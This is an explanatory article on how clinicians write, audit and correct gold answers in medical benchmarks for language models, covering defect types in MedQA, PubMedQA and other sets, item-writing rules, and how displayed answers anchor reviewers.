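# How clinicians write, check and correct the gold answers in medical benchmarks for language models

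## What a gold answer is and how it can be wrong

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of health questions that researchers use to measure and compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each item is a question and any material that comes with it, such as a case description, a research abstract or a list of answer options. The gold answer is the one the benchmark's makers recorded as correct for that item. An evaluator sends the item to the model and compares the reply with the gold answer. The score is usually the percentage of items on which the two agree.

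Exam boards and publishers of practice questions supplied many of the gold answers now in use. Clinicians wrote others, and language models drafted some. Developers use gold answers to train models as well as to test them. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026) brings together 30 open medical benchmarks and identifies eight with separate training questions, which developers can use to reward a model when its reply matches the gold answer.

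In early runs, Warner and colleagues saw models lose points for correct answers in an unexpected format. They wrote a grading program that accepts the option's letter, its text or both. It still marks a reply as incorrect if the model gives the wrong letter followed by the text of the right option.

### Four common formats

MedQA, the best-known multiple-choice set, draws its English questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors take to practise there. The usual test set has 1,273 questions with four options each. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard page from a company that tests language models, gives a typical example. A 27-year-old woman has a genetic disease of a chloride transporter, a history of chronic bronchitis, and an infertile brother with similar infections. The test-taker must pick the most likely complication of a vitamin deficiency. Her disease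 is cystic fibrosis, which makes it harder to absorb fat-soluble vitamins, including vitamin K. Too little vitamin K slows clotting, so the correct answer is a prolonged PT, a measure of clotting time. The other three options describe the effects of lacking various B vitamins.

Each PubMedQA item pairs the abstract of a published biomedical study with the question in the study's title, and the answer is yes, no or maybe. In one item, the question is whether assessing the small follicles in the ovaries predicts the outcome of IVF better than the patient's age and hormone level do, and the gold answer is "maybe".

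In MedCalc-Bench, the model reads a patient note and calculates a value. The benchmark has 1,100 items, 20 for each of 55 clinical calculators. For HAS-BLED, a score of bleeding risk, the model has to find which risk factors the patient has and add up the points. Other items require a formula. A point total or a date must match the gold answer exactly, but a decimal result may differ by up to 5%.

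A good reply to a worried patient can take many forms, so HealthBench grades free-text replies against criteria instead of a gold answer. Physicians wrote criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations, and a reply either meets or does not meet each one. If the user describes signs of an emergency, for instance, a criterion might require the reply to direct them to urgent care. In total, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 distinct criteria.

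Some free-text tests keep a single gold phrase and use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether a reply means the same thing. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, did this with questions from MedQA and two other exam-style sets, after removing the answer options. They hired a veterinarian to check 50 of the judge's verdicts, who fully accepted all but one. In that case, the tested model had answered "DNA damage" where the gold answer specified breaks in double-stranded DNA.

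Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the answer options were removed. Nananukul and Kejriwal infer that models rely heavily on the options. They are probably right, but keeping the same gold answers may also explain part of the drop. Many exam questions call for the best of the listed options, and without the list a clinician could give a sensible answer that differs from the gold answer.

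### Mismatches and model errors

A gold answer is an estimate of the clinically correct answer, which is the one that careful, qualified clinicians would give from the item as written. The two usually match. An item is defective if they differ, if the item lacks information needed to answer it, or if several answers are defensible and the benchmark accepts only one.

A mismatch is any difference between a model's answer and the gold answer, whichever is wrong. A mismatch is a model error only if the item is not defective. Benchmark scores count mismatches, although most readers of a score want to know about model errors.

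A defective gold answer can also raise a model's score. The model may get credit for a reply that a clinician would reject, either because it makes the same mistake as whoever recorded the answer or because its training data included the question and answer. Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer judge models had enough medical knowledge to correct poor gold answers, which they describe as both a benefit and a problem. These corrections may make the grade fairer, but the grade then no longer measures agreement with the recorded answer.

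### Four kinds of defect

Two recent papers print real benchmark questions, each with a clinician's objection. For *Medmarks*, a practising physician read samples from MedQA, PubMedQA, MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and CareQA (healthcare exam questions). The physician considered whether each question was clear and gave enough clinical context, and whether the proposed answers were correct. Warner and colleagues publish examples but no count, so their review is evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often.

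In *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) built MedicalAgentsBench, a set of 862 hard questions, from questions in eight existing benchmarks that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly. Four medical students in their clinical years then looked for faults. If one student flagged a question, the group discussed it and removed it if at least two agreed with the concern. They removed 21 questions: 5 for wrong answers, 5 for poor clinical context and 11 for clinical irrelevance.

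Irrelevance to medicine is a different complaint from the rest. One removed question was about how satisfaction changes over a long marriage. Its gold answer may well be right, but a model that gets it wrong has hardly made a medical error.

The students may have missed some errors. One worked solution in the same paper concerns a man who delivers packages and has a fever, a dry cough and a widened shadow near the heart on his X-ray. The gold answer, a bacterium with a D-glutamate capsule, is correct, but the solution attributes that capsule to *Streptococcus pneumoniae* when it belongs to the anthrax bacterium. If reviewers can miss a mistake like this in an explanation, they can presumably miss a wrong answer too.

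#### Missing information

Exam questions often depend on a picture, which tends to get lost when someone copies the text into a dataset. One MedQA item in the *Medmarks* review refers to a missing photograph of a young woman's nails and asks which other finding is most likely. The text describes her only as well and embarrassed by how her nails look. Another item refers to a missing ECG, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and another to a missing study summary. Items can also lack smaller details. A MedMCQA item on the concentration of tropicamide, a drug in eye drops, has the options 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, with no units.

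The clinically correct response to such an item is to abstain, which means recording that the information given is not enough to answer it. Ordinary multiple-choice scoring does not allow for abstention.

A model can sometimes still reach the gold answer when a question's figure is missing, however. Shao and colleagues excluded a MedQA question about a man with a stubborn rash because the image was missing. The text still mentions scaly patches, plaques, widespread reddening of the skin and a suspected malignancy, which together point fairly strongly to the gold answer, a tumour of T cells in the skin. A model could reach that answer by an informed guess. In cases like this the defect does not lower the model's score, and the score may overstate what anyone could properly conclude from the text.

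#### A wrong gold answer

The clearest example is in the speech pathology part of the MedExQA benchmark. The question is which cranial nerve is associated with chewing, and the gold answer is the ninth, the glossopharyngeal nerve, which serves taste and swallowing. The fifth, the trigeminal nerve, controls the main chewing muscles and was also an option. A model that correctly chooses the trigeminal nerve is therefore marked wrong, while the point goes to any model that chooses the glossopharyngeal.

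A calculated score can be wrong because of an error at an earlier step, such as taking the values from the note. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a MedCalc-Bench label in which a model had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin.

#### Several defensible answers

A CareQA item describes a diabetic patient with a high fever and a large, hot, painful swelling near the anus, where the skin has begun to die. The treatment options include surgical drainage, and antibiotics followed by waiting. The *Medmarks* physician commented that antibiotics should also be given, but no option combines them with surgery, so a model has to choose between parts of a treatment.

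Careless wording can have the same effect. A MedMCQA item begins "HIV can" and offers four endings, among them "Cross blood-brain barrier" and "RNA virus". The physician objected that the choices do not fit the opening. Both of these endings are also true of HIV, so a candidate who ignores the grammar has at least two true statements to pick from.

The problem is subtler in PubMedQA, whose items depend on how much qualification separates a "yes" from a "maybe". All twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal examined answered "yes" to the IVF question, for which the gold answer is "maybe". Another item is about whether the Barthel index, a score of how well a patient manages everyday tasks, is adequate on its own as a measure of outcome after a stroke. The gold answer is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no". Such agreement is a reason to recheck an item, but it does not prove the gold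 answer wrong, because models trained on overlapping text can share a mistake. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe these items as needing review, not as confirmed errors.

#### An outdated gold answer

Some gold answers were right when recorded but have since become wrong. The problem is worst where guidelines change quickly. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the guideline for non-small-cell lung cancer goes through four to six versions a year, and that only 43.8% of the questions on it in an older benchmark still agreed with current guidance. On those questions, every model the researchers had updated scored lower than the original model. Few of the liver cancer questions in the same benchmark were out of date.

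#### How the four kinds compare

An audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal gives a rough indication of which defects are most common. They had a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the gold answers of 612 questions from four benchmarks. A second reviewer, told to defend the published answer, re-examined every flag and upheld 125. Of these, 63 were for ambiguous or otherwise flawed questions, 37 for an equally defensible alternative answer, 22 for a wrong gold answer and 3 for an outdated one. Plainly wrong answers therefore seem to be a minority of the defects, but the proportions are only suggestive, because no clinician has confirmed the flags and the audit mostly covered questions that models had missed or disagreed about.

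The flags were also concentrated on the questions that models missed. They fell on 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, 60 of the 445 that divided the four leading models, and none of 60 questions that every model had solved. MedicalAgentsBench and other sets that select for difficulty by keeping the questions most models miss therefore collect defective questions along with hard ones, so five wrong gold answers may well be an undercount.

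### Why defects matter more as scores rise

In 2022 a leading model scored 60.2% on MedQA. By 16 April 2026 the top model on the Vals AI leaderboard, OpenAI's o1, scored 96.52%, and the tenth scored 95.88%. Vals AI says almost all recent releases score above 95%, so it has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

A little arithmetic shows what this does to the meaning of a score. Suppose that a share *d* of the items is defective and that the model's answer differs from the gold answer on a fraction *q* of those. If its score is *S*, its error rate on the sound items is

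*e* = (1 − *S* − *qd*) / (1 − *d*)

Nananukul and Kejriwal cite 3.3% as the average share of wrong labels in ten widely used machine-learning test sets. Those sets are not medical, so using 3.3% for *d* here is only an illustration. With a score of 60.2%, the error rate on sound items is 39.5% if the model's answers differ from the gold answers on half of the defective items, and 37.7% if they differ on all of them. Either way, the model gets well over a third of the sound questions wrong, and the defects barely matter. With a score of 96.52%, the corresponding error rates are 1.9% and 0.2%. The gap of about 3.5 points between that score and 100% could come mainly from model errors or almost entirely from defective items, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

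Wrong gold answers can leave rankings almost unchanged, because an item that every model misses lowers all scores equally. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 flagged questions, each model gained two to three points and the order stayed the same, apart from one tie that broke. Differences at the top of MedQA are hard to interpret anyway. On 1,273 questions, a score of 94.7% has a 95% confidence interval from 93.3% to 95.8%, which is wider than the gap between first and tenth place on the Vals AI list.

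Wrong gold answers can also account for part of a low score. The best result on PubMedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests was 81.6%, hardly above the 81.2% that GPT-4 reached in 2023. All twelve models missed the same 42 of its 500 items, and those items make up nearly half of the best model's errors. If some of their gold answers are wrong, models have less room to improve than the score suggests.

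## Writing the question and its gold answer

Whether those 42 PubMedQA answers are wrong depends partly on what the annotators who assigned them meant to record. Their job was to report what one study had found, which may not be true of patients in general. Anyone who writes a medical question must similarly choose a source for the right answer, which may be an exam bank, a clinical guideline, a published study, a patient's record or expert opinion.

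### Choosing the source of authority

An exam bank comes with answers, and often with figures on how candidates performed. The answers show which option the examiners wanted, but not whether a doctor in another country or a later year should choose it. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built *MedXpertQA*, a set of 4,460 questions mainly from American licensing and specialty board exams, and note that it mostly follows American practice.

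The writer can cite a guideline, but there is seldom only one. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares American guidelines on osteoporosis with those of German-speaking countries. Both aim to find patients at high risk of a fracture and draw on the same international research. The American guideline combines bone density with FRAX, a risk calculator with about 10 variables. The German-language guideline uses a calculator based on bone density, gender, age and about 50 other variables. A patient near the treatment threshold could plausibly qualify under one guideline but not the other.

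Advice can also differ from one hospital to the next. *When Documents Disagree* (2026) compares handbooks from transplant centres. The heart centres that covered the question all agreed on whether blood type affects the wait for a heart, which is a matter of established allocation policy. Some centres contradicted each other on dental care after a transplant, and the recommended schedules for blood tests varied widely. A writer can therefore ask about blood type without naming a hospital, but a question about dental care or blood test schedules has no single gold answer unless it names the centre whose rules apply.

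Even when one guideline clearly applies, following it is not always the best care. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), which takes its standard from the reference work *BMJ Best Practice*, lists the patient's preferences, other illnesses and a shortage of resources as reasons a doctor might depart from a guideline. A benchmark question has to rule these out or describe them.

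A question about a patient record may have several readings. Whether a patient's kidney function is stable, for example, may have one answer for this admission and another for the past five years, even from the same record. For *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), four physicians reviewed alternative readings of 100 such questions. Each reading was narrower than the original question in its time frame, clinical focus or form of answer. The physicians accepted at least one alternative reading for 87 of the questions.

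Records are also easy to misread. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), an emergency physician on the project checked reference answers about hospital records and rated only 44% fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. Faulty reference answers accounted for 63% of the cases in which the automatic grader wrongly failed a model. These figures rest on one reviewer's judgement, but the share of bad answers is too large for that alone to explain.

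Experts can answer questions about cases that no document covers, but one expert's answer is weak evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries averaged 70.8% on dermatology questions without help. Errors in the gold answers may have lowered that score, but a project that used one such doctor's answers to similar questions as its gold answers would probably start with many wrong ones.

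Experts and guidelines can also conflict. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026), a position paper, cites large studies in which actual care followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. It also shows that agreement between clinicians and a model proves little about the accuracy of either. In one dataset, the pattern of agreement between clinicians and GPT-4.1 fits equally well whether the clinicians are 87.6% accurate and the model 66.2%, or the clinicians are 78.5% accurate and the model is always right. Deciding between these possibilities would require a source independent of both the clinicians and the model.

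### PubMedQA: recording what one study found

Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, took published studies as their authority. They collected papers with a question for a title and an abstract with a separate conclusion, and cut the conclusion from the text that models would see. Two medical students then labelled 1,000 of them as follows:

1. They drew a paper at random and discarded it if "yes", "no" or "maybe" could not answer its title. About half failed this test (1,091 of 2,173).
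2. One student read the question, the abstract and the conclusion, and chose an answer.
3. The other read the question and the abstract without the conclusion, and chose an answer.
4. If the answers matched, that became the gold answer. If not, the students discussed the paper and dropped it if they could not agree.

The student who saw the researchers' conclusion mostly had to reduce it to one word. The other student's answer tested whether the abstract alone supports that conclusion, which matters because models are given only the abstract.

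Jin and colleagues do not report how often the students agreed, but their other figures imply a raw agreement rate between 68.4% and 78.0% on the 500 test items. The student who saw the conclusion matched the final answer on 452 items (90.4%), and the student who did not see it matched on 390 (78.0%). Any answer they shared became final, so they agreed on at most 390 items. The two totals add up to 842, which is 342 more than the number of items, so both students matched the final answer, and therefore each other, on at least 342. They agreed on exactly 342 if every discussion ended in one of the two original answers, and on more if they sometimes settled on a third, such as "maybe" after a "yes" and a "no".

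Jin and colleagues suggest that as few as 1% of the gold answers may be wrong because both students made the same mistake. They multiply the students' error rates (9.6% and 22%) and halve the result. The 1% is better read as a minimum. The multiplication assumes that the students' mistakes were independent, but two people reading the same abstract are likely to misread the same sentence. The error rates also come from comparison with answers that the students settled themselves.

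The definitions of the three answers matter as much as the procedure. "Yes" means the study's results point that way, for instance through a significant difference between the treated group and the control group, and "no" means they do not. "Maybe" is for studies in which the answer holds under some conditions but not others, or for only some of several treatments, and does not mean that the evidence is weak. A trial too small to detect a benefit therefore yields a "no", although a cautious doctor might say that nobody knows yet. A model that receives only the question and the abstract is not given these definitions, which may explain some of its mismatches on "maybe" items.

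One item asks whether giving statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. In the study, 16% of patients on statins developed it, compared with 33% of the others, so the gold answer is "yes". If a larger trial found no benefit, "yes" would still be correct for this item but would be poor medical advice.

The difference matters because researchers now reuse the questions without the abstracts, as in *SEMA-RAG* (2026) and *MedCite* (2025). An example in *MedCite* is "Is anorectal endosonography valuable?", with the gold answer "yes". Endosonography is ultrasound from inside the body. Removing the abstract makes this sound question defective, because readers can no longer tell what the procedure might be valuable for or what the alternative is.

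### Choosing the writers

Medical students can reasonably judge whether a conclusion amounts to a "yes", but choosing a treatment takes more training, and the right choice may depend on where the writer works. A family doctor and a cardiologist could give different next steps for the same chest pain, because the cardiologist has tests available and the family doctor has to decide whether to refer. Matching writers to items by specialty is also difficult across countries, which divide medicine into different specialties. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) counts 24 specialties in the United States, about 34 in Germany and 84 in Britain's National Health Service.

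*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,275 questions meant to fit African practice, collected from 621 contributors in 16 countries, most of them African. Of these, 10,000 are questions a patient might ask, and 3,910 are multiple-choice questions from professors at medical schools in five countries. Clinicians could use only African sources, which ruled out American exam preparation material, and no one could contribute more than 300 questions.

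The paper gives several reasons why answers differ by region. Some communities give vaccines such as the one against HPV earlier or later because of access problems. Skin lesions look different on darker skin, cancer patients often reach a doctor later, and the usual drug or scan may not be available. Clinicians who rated the human answers to multiple-choice questions marked only about a fifth (314 of 1,430 ratings) as needing at least some local African expertise.

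Olatunji and colleagues had a team of clinicians check each prospective contributor's questions, answers and explanations against standard references. Candidates needed at least 80% positive ratings to contribute. This keeps out careless writers, but a contributor could pass with one poor submission in five. In later blind ratings, clinicians rated the human answers to multiple-choice questions 4.63 out of 5 for correctness on average, slightly below GPT-4o's 4.72, so the human answers were good but not clearly better than those of a model they might be used to grade.

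The effect of country is hard to isolate in this dataset. GPT-4o scored 87% on the professors' questions from Kenya and 70% on those from South Africa. But all 54 South African questions were about paediatrics, a subject on which models scored poorly, while the Kenyan ones covered more than 20 specialties. To compare countries, a project needs similar questions from each.

For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties wrote 7,606 vignettes, or short cases. Each gave the situation, background, assessment and recommendation, in that order. Then 51 doctors replied as if advising a nurse. They listed up to three possible diagnoses, identified the most likely one where appropriate, and said what to do. More than half of these doctors had less than a year's experience,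 which is typical of those who advise nurses in Kenyan public clinics.

The study had six family physicians with 10 to 16 years' experience grade the doctors' and the models' replies on 11 scales, without knowing who had written them. It did not treat the doctors' replies as gold answers. The doctors averaged 2.86 out of 5 for following guidelines, and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. Scoring the models by how closely they matched the doctors would have penalised many of the better replies.

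The comparison is not quite fair to the doctors. They were writing for a trained nurse, and their median answer was 100 words long. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary care, and the models' median answer lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. Some of the doctors' omissions may also have been sensible given what a clinic has in stock. Even so, doctors with local experience seem better suited to writing realistic questions than to supplying the only accepted answer.

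### Writing the stem and the options

A multiple-choice item has a stem, which describes the case and ends in a question, and a list of options. ACVIM (2025), the American college for specialists in veterinary internal medicine, advises writers to start by writing down in a sentence or two what the question should test.

The item-writing guide from the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021) allows the wrong options, or distractors, in a question with one best answer to be partly right, provided that experts can rank all the options on one scale. In its example, a man develops spreading weakness and loses his reflexes shortly after a respiratory infection. Several of the listed diagnoses are possible, but experts would agree that Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, is the most likely.

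A sample question in *AfriMed-QA* breaks this rule. A woman with HIV has muscle pain, weakness and a raised muscle enzyme, and the gold answer is polymyositis, an inflammation of the muscles. Another option is "Myopathy", which means any muscle disease and so includes polymyositis. Both answers are true, so the test-taker has to guess that the writer wanted the more specific one.

The simplest check in NBME's guide is to cover the options and try to answer from the stem alone. An item that passes should also work as a free-text question. The guide also warns against loose phrases such as "is associated with". Its example is a question about which findings are associated with a hole between the lower chambers of a child's heart. The answer depends on the child's age, the severity of the defect and whether anyone has treated it, so even highly expert clinicians will answer differently if they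 assume different things. Stating these details in the stem might resolve the disagreement.

#### What reviewers found in MedXpertQA

Zuo and colleagues altered existing exam questions so that models could not answer them just by recalling the originals. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword the questions. They also removed distractors that few candidates had chosen and had the models write new ones, until each question in the text subset had ten options. Questions in the image subset have five because their options often depend on the picture, which makes it hard to add more.

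Licensed physicians then reviewed the results. They first checked whether the original question was sound and answerable, then compared the new wording with it for lost facts, new errors and contradictions. They also checked whether the new options fitted the question. They found these faults:

| Fault | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inapplicable options | 399 | – |
| Inconsistent information | 73 | 217 |
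| Badly formatted question | 15 | 100 |
| Inconsistent narrative | 5 | 70 |
| Source of the question left in the text | – | 53 |
| Badly formatted options | 21 | – |
| Unreasonable options | 15 | – |

Of the 2,578 text questions that went to review, 399 (about 15%) had inapplicable options. The reviewer guidelines give the example of an option reading "Image 5" when the question has only four images. The image subset had no such options, which suggests that the added distractors caused most of them. An inapplicable distractor usually only makes a question easier. Inconsistent information is rarer in the text subset but more serious, because a changed fact can change the correct answer. The physicians corrected most of the faulty questions and deleted 223 across the two subsets.

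Some faults probably remain. One published sample asks which of a patient's current medicines is causing a problem, but four of its ten options are drugs he does not take. The reviewers' guidelines also contain no explicit check that each new distractor is less defensible than the gold answer, even though every added option increases the risk of a second defensible answer.

Like MedicalAgentsBench, the set may also have collected defective questions by selecting for difficulty. Zuo and colleagues looked for questions that exam candidates found hard, as measured by the Brier score:

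*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)²

*N* is the number of options, *ŷᵢ* is the share of candidates who chose option *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 for the gold answer and 0 for the rest. Suppose 90% of candidates choose the gold answer on a five-option question and 10% choose one other option. The score is 0.004, which indicates an easy question. If someone records the 10% option as the gold answer by mistake, the score rises to 0.324 and the question looks very hard.

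### Recording the answer and the reason for it

If the record gives only the letter of the correct option, a later reviewer has little basis for checking it. The record should also include the reason for the answer, any acceptable alternatives, the writer's specialty and country, and the source, with the passage quoted and the date of access. If a language model drafted the answer, the record should show that too.

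*AfriMed-QA* required clinicians to enter an explanation with each multiple-choice answer but did not require this of professors, its most senior writers, so their answers came with the least information for anyone to check. Zuo and colleagues collected explanations but withhold the sources of their questions to keep the questions out of training data. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes doubtful answers harder for outsiders to trace.

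*Doctorina MedBench* (2026) has a fuller record for each of its invented cases, listing the main diagnosis, other acceptable names for it, alternative diagnoses, and which tests are required or only allowed. At least two physicians reviewed each case, but the team did not keep a complete record of where they had disagreed before settling the answer, so later users cannot always tell which answers were disputed.

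### What the annotation guideline must fix

Much of the disagreement described so far arises because nobody made the necessary decisions in advance. Those decisions belong in an annotation guideline, the written instructions for everyone who writes or assigns gold answers.

The instructions for question writers should list the allowed references and their editions, which one takes precedence if they conflict, and whether a clinician may overrule them based on experience. For scores and formulas, the instructions should specify the version, units and rounding. Units matter because a blood glucose of 7 is roughly normal in millimoles per litre but life-threatening in milligrams per decilitre.

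"Best next step" needs a definition because it could mean the action most likely to save the patient's life, the most informative test, or whatever comes first. A workable definition is the first thing a clinician of a stated level should do, with only the information in the stem and the facilities of a stated setting. For the CareQA patient with the infected swelling, this definition might have put surgery ahead of antibiotics without implying that he needed only one of them.

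The guideline also has to say when annotators should abstain and how to record an abstention. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) describes a well-known dataset of mushrooms, all labelled from a field guide as either edible or poisonous. The edibility of some was unknown, and the dataset no longer shows which. Medical items can lose the same information if annotators must always pick an option. One MedCalc-Bench item applies a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar is low. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* suggests keeping such items and changing the gold answer to "N/A", so that they test whether a model detects the problem. An annotator who merely lacks the expertise to answer should pass the item to a colleague instead of recording an abstention.

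A trial on a small batch shows whether the instructions work. In the Kenyan study, the doctors began with a four-day workshop in which they reviewed some of the vignettes, noted which were unsuitable or incomplete and why, and agreed on how much practical advice a reply should contain. The researchers dropped the rejected vignettes without rewriting them. After this and a later check for poor replies, 5,107 of the 7,606 vignettes remained. Since about a third were lost, it would be better to run the trial before the nurses had written thousands of cases. If several annotators separately answer the same 30 or so items, the organisers can see which disagreements come from gaps in the instructions, fill those gaps, and try again on a fresh batch.

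## Having a second clinician check the gold answer

Clear instructions prevent some errors, but a clinician who follows them can still misread a case or record the wrong option. Many benchmark makers therefore ask a second clinician to check the gold answers, or a sample of them. The second clinician's findings depend heavily on what they see before they decide.

### Three procedures

The item on which cranial nerve is associated with chewing, with its wrong gold answer of the ninth nerve, shows how the procedures differ.

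In blind review, the second clinician answers from the question and options alone, without seeing the gold answer or anyone else's. A reviewer who remembers the anatomy will choose the fifth nerve, and the conflict with the wrong gold answer alerts the organisers. Because the reviewer has only the question to work from, blind review is also the best way to find a missing ECG or missing units. It fails when both clinicians make the same mistake, for instance because both trained before a guideline changed. It also raises false alarms when the reviewer is wrong.

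A checker sees the first clinician's answer, usually with the reasoning, and corrects it where necessary. This suits long answers, because two clinicians who write a treatment plan separately will differ in many harmless ways. Seeing the reasoning lets the checker point to a specific false step, such as a claim that the ninth cranial nerve moves the jaw. But a checker who follows the first clinician's reasoning is also more likely to accept its starting assumptions.

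The quickest method is to show a second clinician the gold answer and ask whether it is right. The clinician can then recognise a good answer they would not have thought of, and will often object to one that is plainly wrong, but omissions are harder to notice. For *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, language models drafted the reference diagnoses, tests and medicines, and at least two physicians jointly reviewed each case. Reviewers can see a wrong drug on such a list, but they have to think of a missing one themselves. Because the physicians worked together, their agreement is also closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

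In a review described as "blinded", the reviewer may still see the reference answer. The emergency physician who rated the reference answers in *ClinicalBench* could see them, but did not know which of two set-ups had produced each model answer. The physician still found fault with many of the reference answers, so showing a reviewer the answer does not guarantee approval, at least when faults are common.

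### The pull of a displayed answer

Anchoring is a reviewer's tendency to shift their judgement towards an answer they have already seen. Studies of anchoring in breast screening are unusually large because two readers routinely examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records of 1.1 million women in England to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had recalled her, the second reader's estimated chance of also recalling her was 74.7% with the decision visible and 69.8% with it hidden. If the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader's estimated chance of recalling her was 2.3% either way. Seeing a recall therefore seems to have led some second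 readers to agree with it.

The difference could partly reflect differences between screening centres, because most centres used only one of the two arrangements. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), which the blinding is very unlikely to have caused. But the six centres that used both arrangements also recalled fewer women overall when the second reader was blinded.

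The first reader's seniority may also influence the second. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 examinations in Scotland, where second readers could choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. This is indirect evidence of anchoring, because the records do not show who looked at the first opinion, but a benchmark team could easily hide the writer's name from the checker as a precaution.

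The pull can be far stronger than five percentage points when the displayed answer is wrong and the reader trusts its source. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced readers were 82.3% and 45.5%.

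Seeing an answer can also help a reviewer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. A reviewer whose judgement moves closer to a displayed gold answer may therefore be learning from it or deferring to it.

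Seeing the gold answer can still anchor reviewers who have already given their own. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis and then saw a model's output. When that output was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The estimate is too imprecise to show how large the effect was. A reviewer's first answer is safe from anchoring only if the organisers record it before showing the gold answer and keep it afterwards.

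Most of this evidence is about images or live diagnosis. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers labelling text anchored on a language model's suggestions, but it leaves open whether specialists would be less influenced.

The review form can also push reviewers towards approving an answer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) hypothesises that people correct fewer suggested labels when a correction takes more work. A form that accepts approval with one click but requires a written reason for an objection would make objecting more work than approving. Asking for a short reason in both cases would be fairer. The order of review matters too. According to *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025), reviewers who go through one annotator's work at a time soon form an opinion of that person, and may then overlook errors or judge sound work too harshly. Mixing several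 writers' items in each batch can reduce this bias.

### Google's staged relabelling of MedQA

Google set the best example of combining blind review with showing reviewers the answer when it rechecked the whole MedQA test set while evaluating Med-Gemini, its family of medical models. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) recruited 18 US primary care physicians and collected at least three independent ratings for each of the 1,273 questions.

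In the first step, the physician saw the question and its four options, and had to:

1. say whether any of the options was appropriate;
2. if so, select one or more;
3. say whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or laboratory result;
4. if so, say whether having it would change the answer.

The second step revealed the gold answer, and the physician had to:

1. say whether their earlier answer had changed;
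2. if so, say again whether any option was appropriate, and select one or more.

The physician answers the prompts about missing information before seeing the gold answer, because someone who already knows the answer can easily feel that the missing ECG was unnecessary. The physician still has to see the gold answer eventually, because someone who has only chosen a different answer has not yet considered whether the gold answer might be right.

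Saab and colleagues counted a gold answer as wrong if the physician's final selection left it out, and a question as ambiguous if the final selection contained more than one option. They then drew a committee of three ratings for each question, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. By unanimous vote, 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% had a wrong gold answer and 0.7% were ambiguous, a total of 7.4%. "Unanimous" slightly overstates the agreement, because the same physician's rating could be drawn more than once for a committee. A question that two of three physicians had flagged would still get a unanimous vote in 8 out of 27 draws.

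#### Anchoring or correction

Saab and colleagues also measured the overlap between the options that different physicians selected for the same question. It averaged about 50% before the reveal and about 75% afterwards.

| Questions | Overlap before the reveal | Overlap after the reveal |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 49.9% | 75.9% |
| Med-Gemini matched the gold answer | 51.2% | 77.9% |
| Med-Gemini did not match it | 36.4% | 54.8% |

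A simple model gives a sense of how many physicians changed their minds. Suppose that each chooses one option, matches the gold answer with probability *m*, and otherwise picks evenly among the other three. Two physicians then agree with probability

*A* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²/3

An agreement of 50% corresponds to an *m* of about 68%, and 75% to about 86%. By this rough estimate, physicians began with a different answer on 32% of the questions and still objected on about 14% after seeing the gold answer, so they dropped somewhat more than half of their objections. Individual ratings differed from the unanimous verdict on wrong gold answers 12.4% of the time, which implies a similar rate of remaining objections, around 15%.

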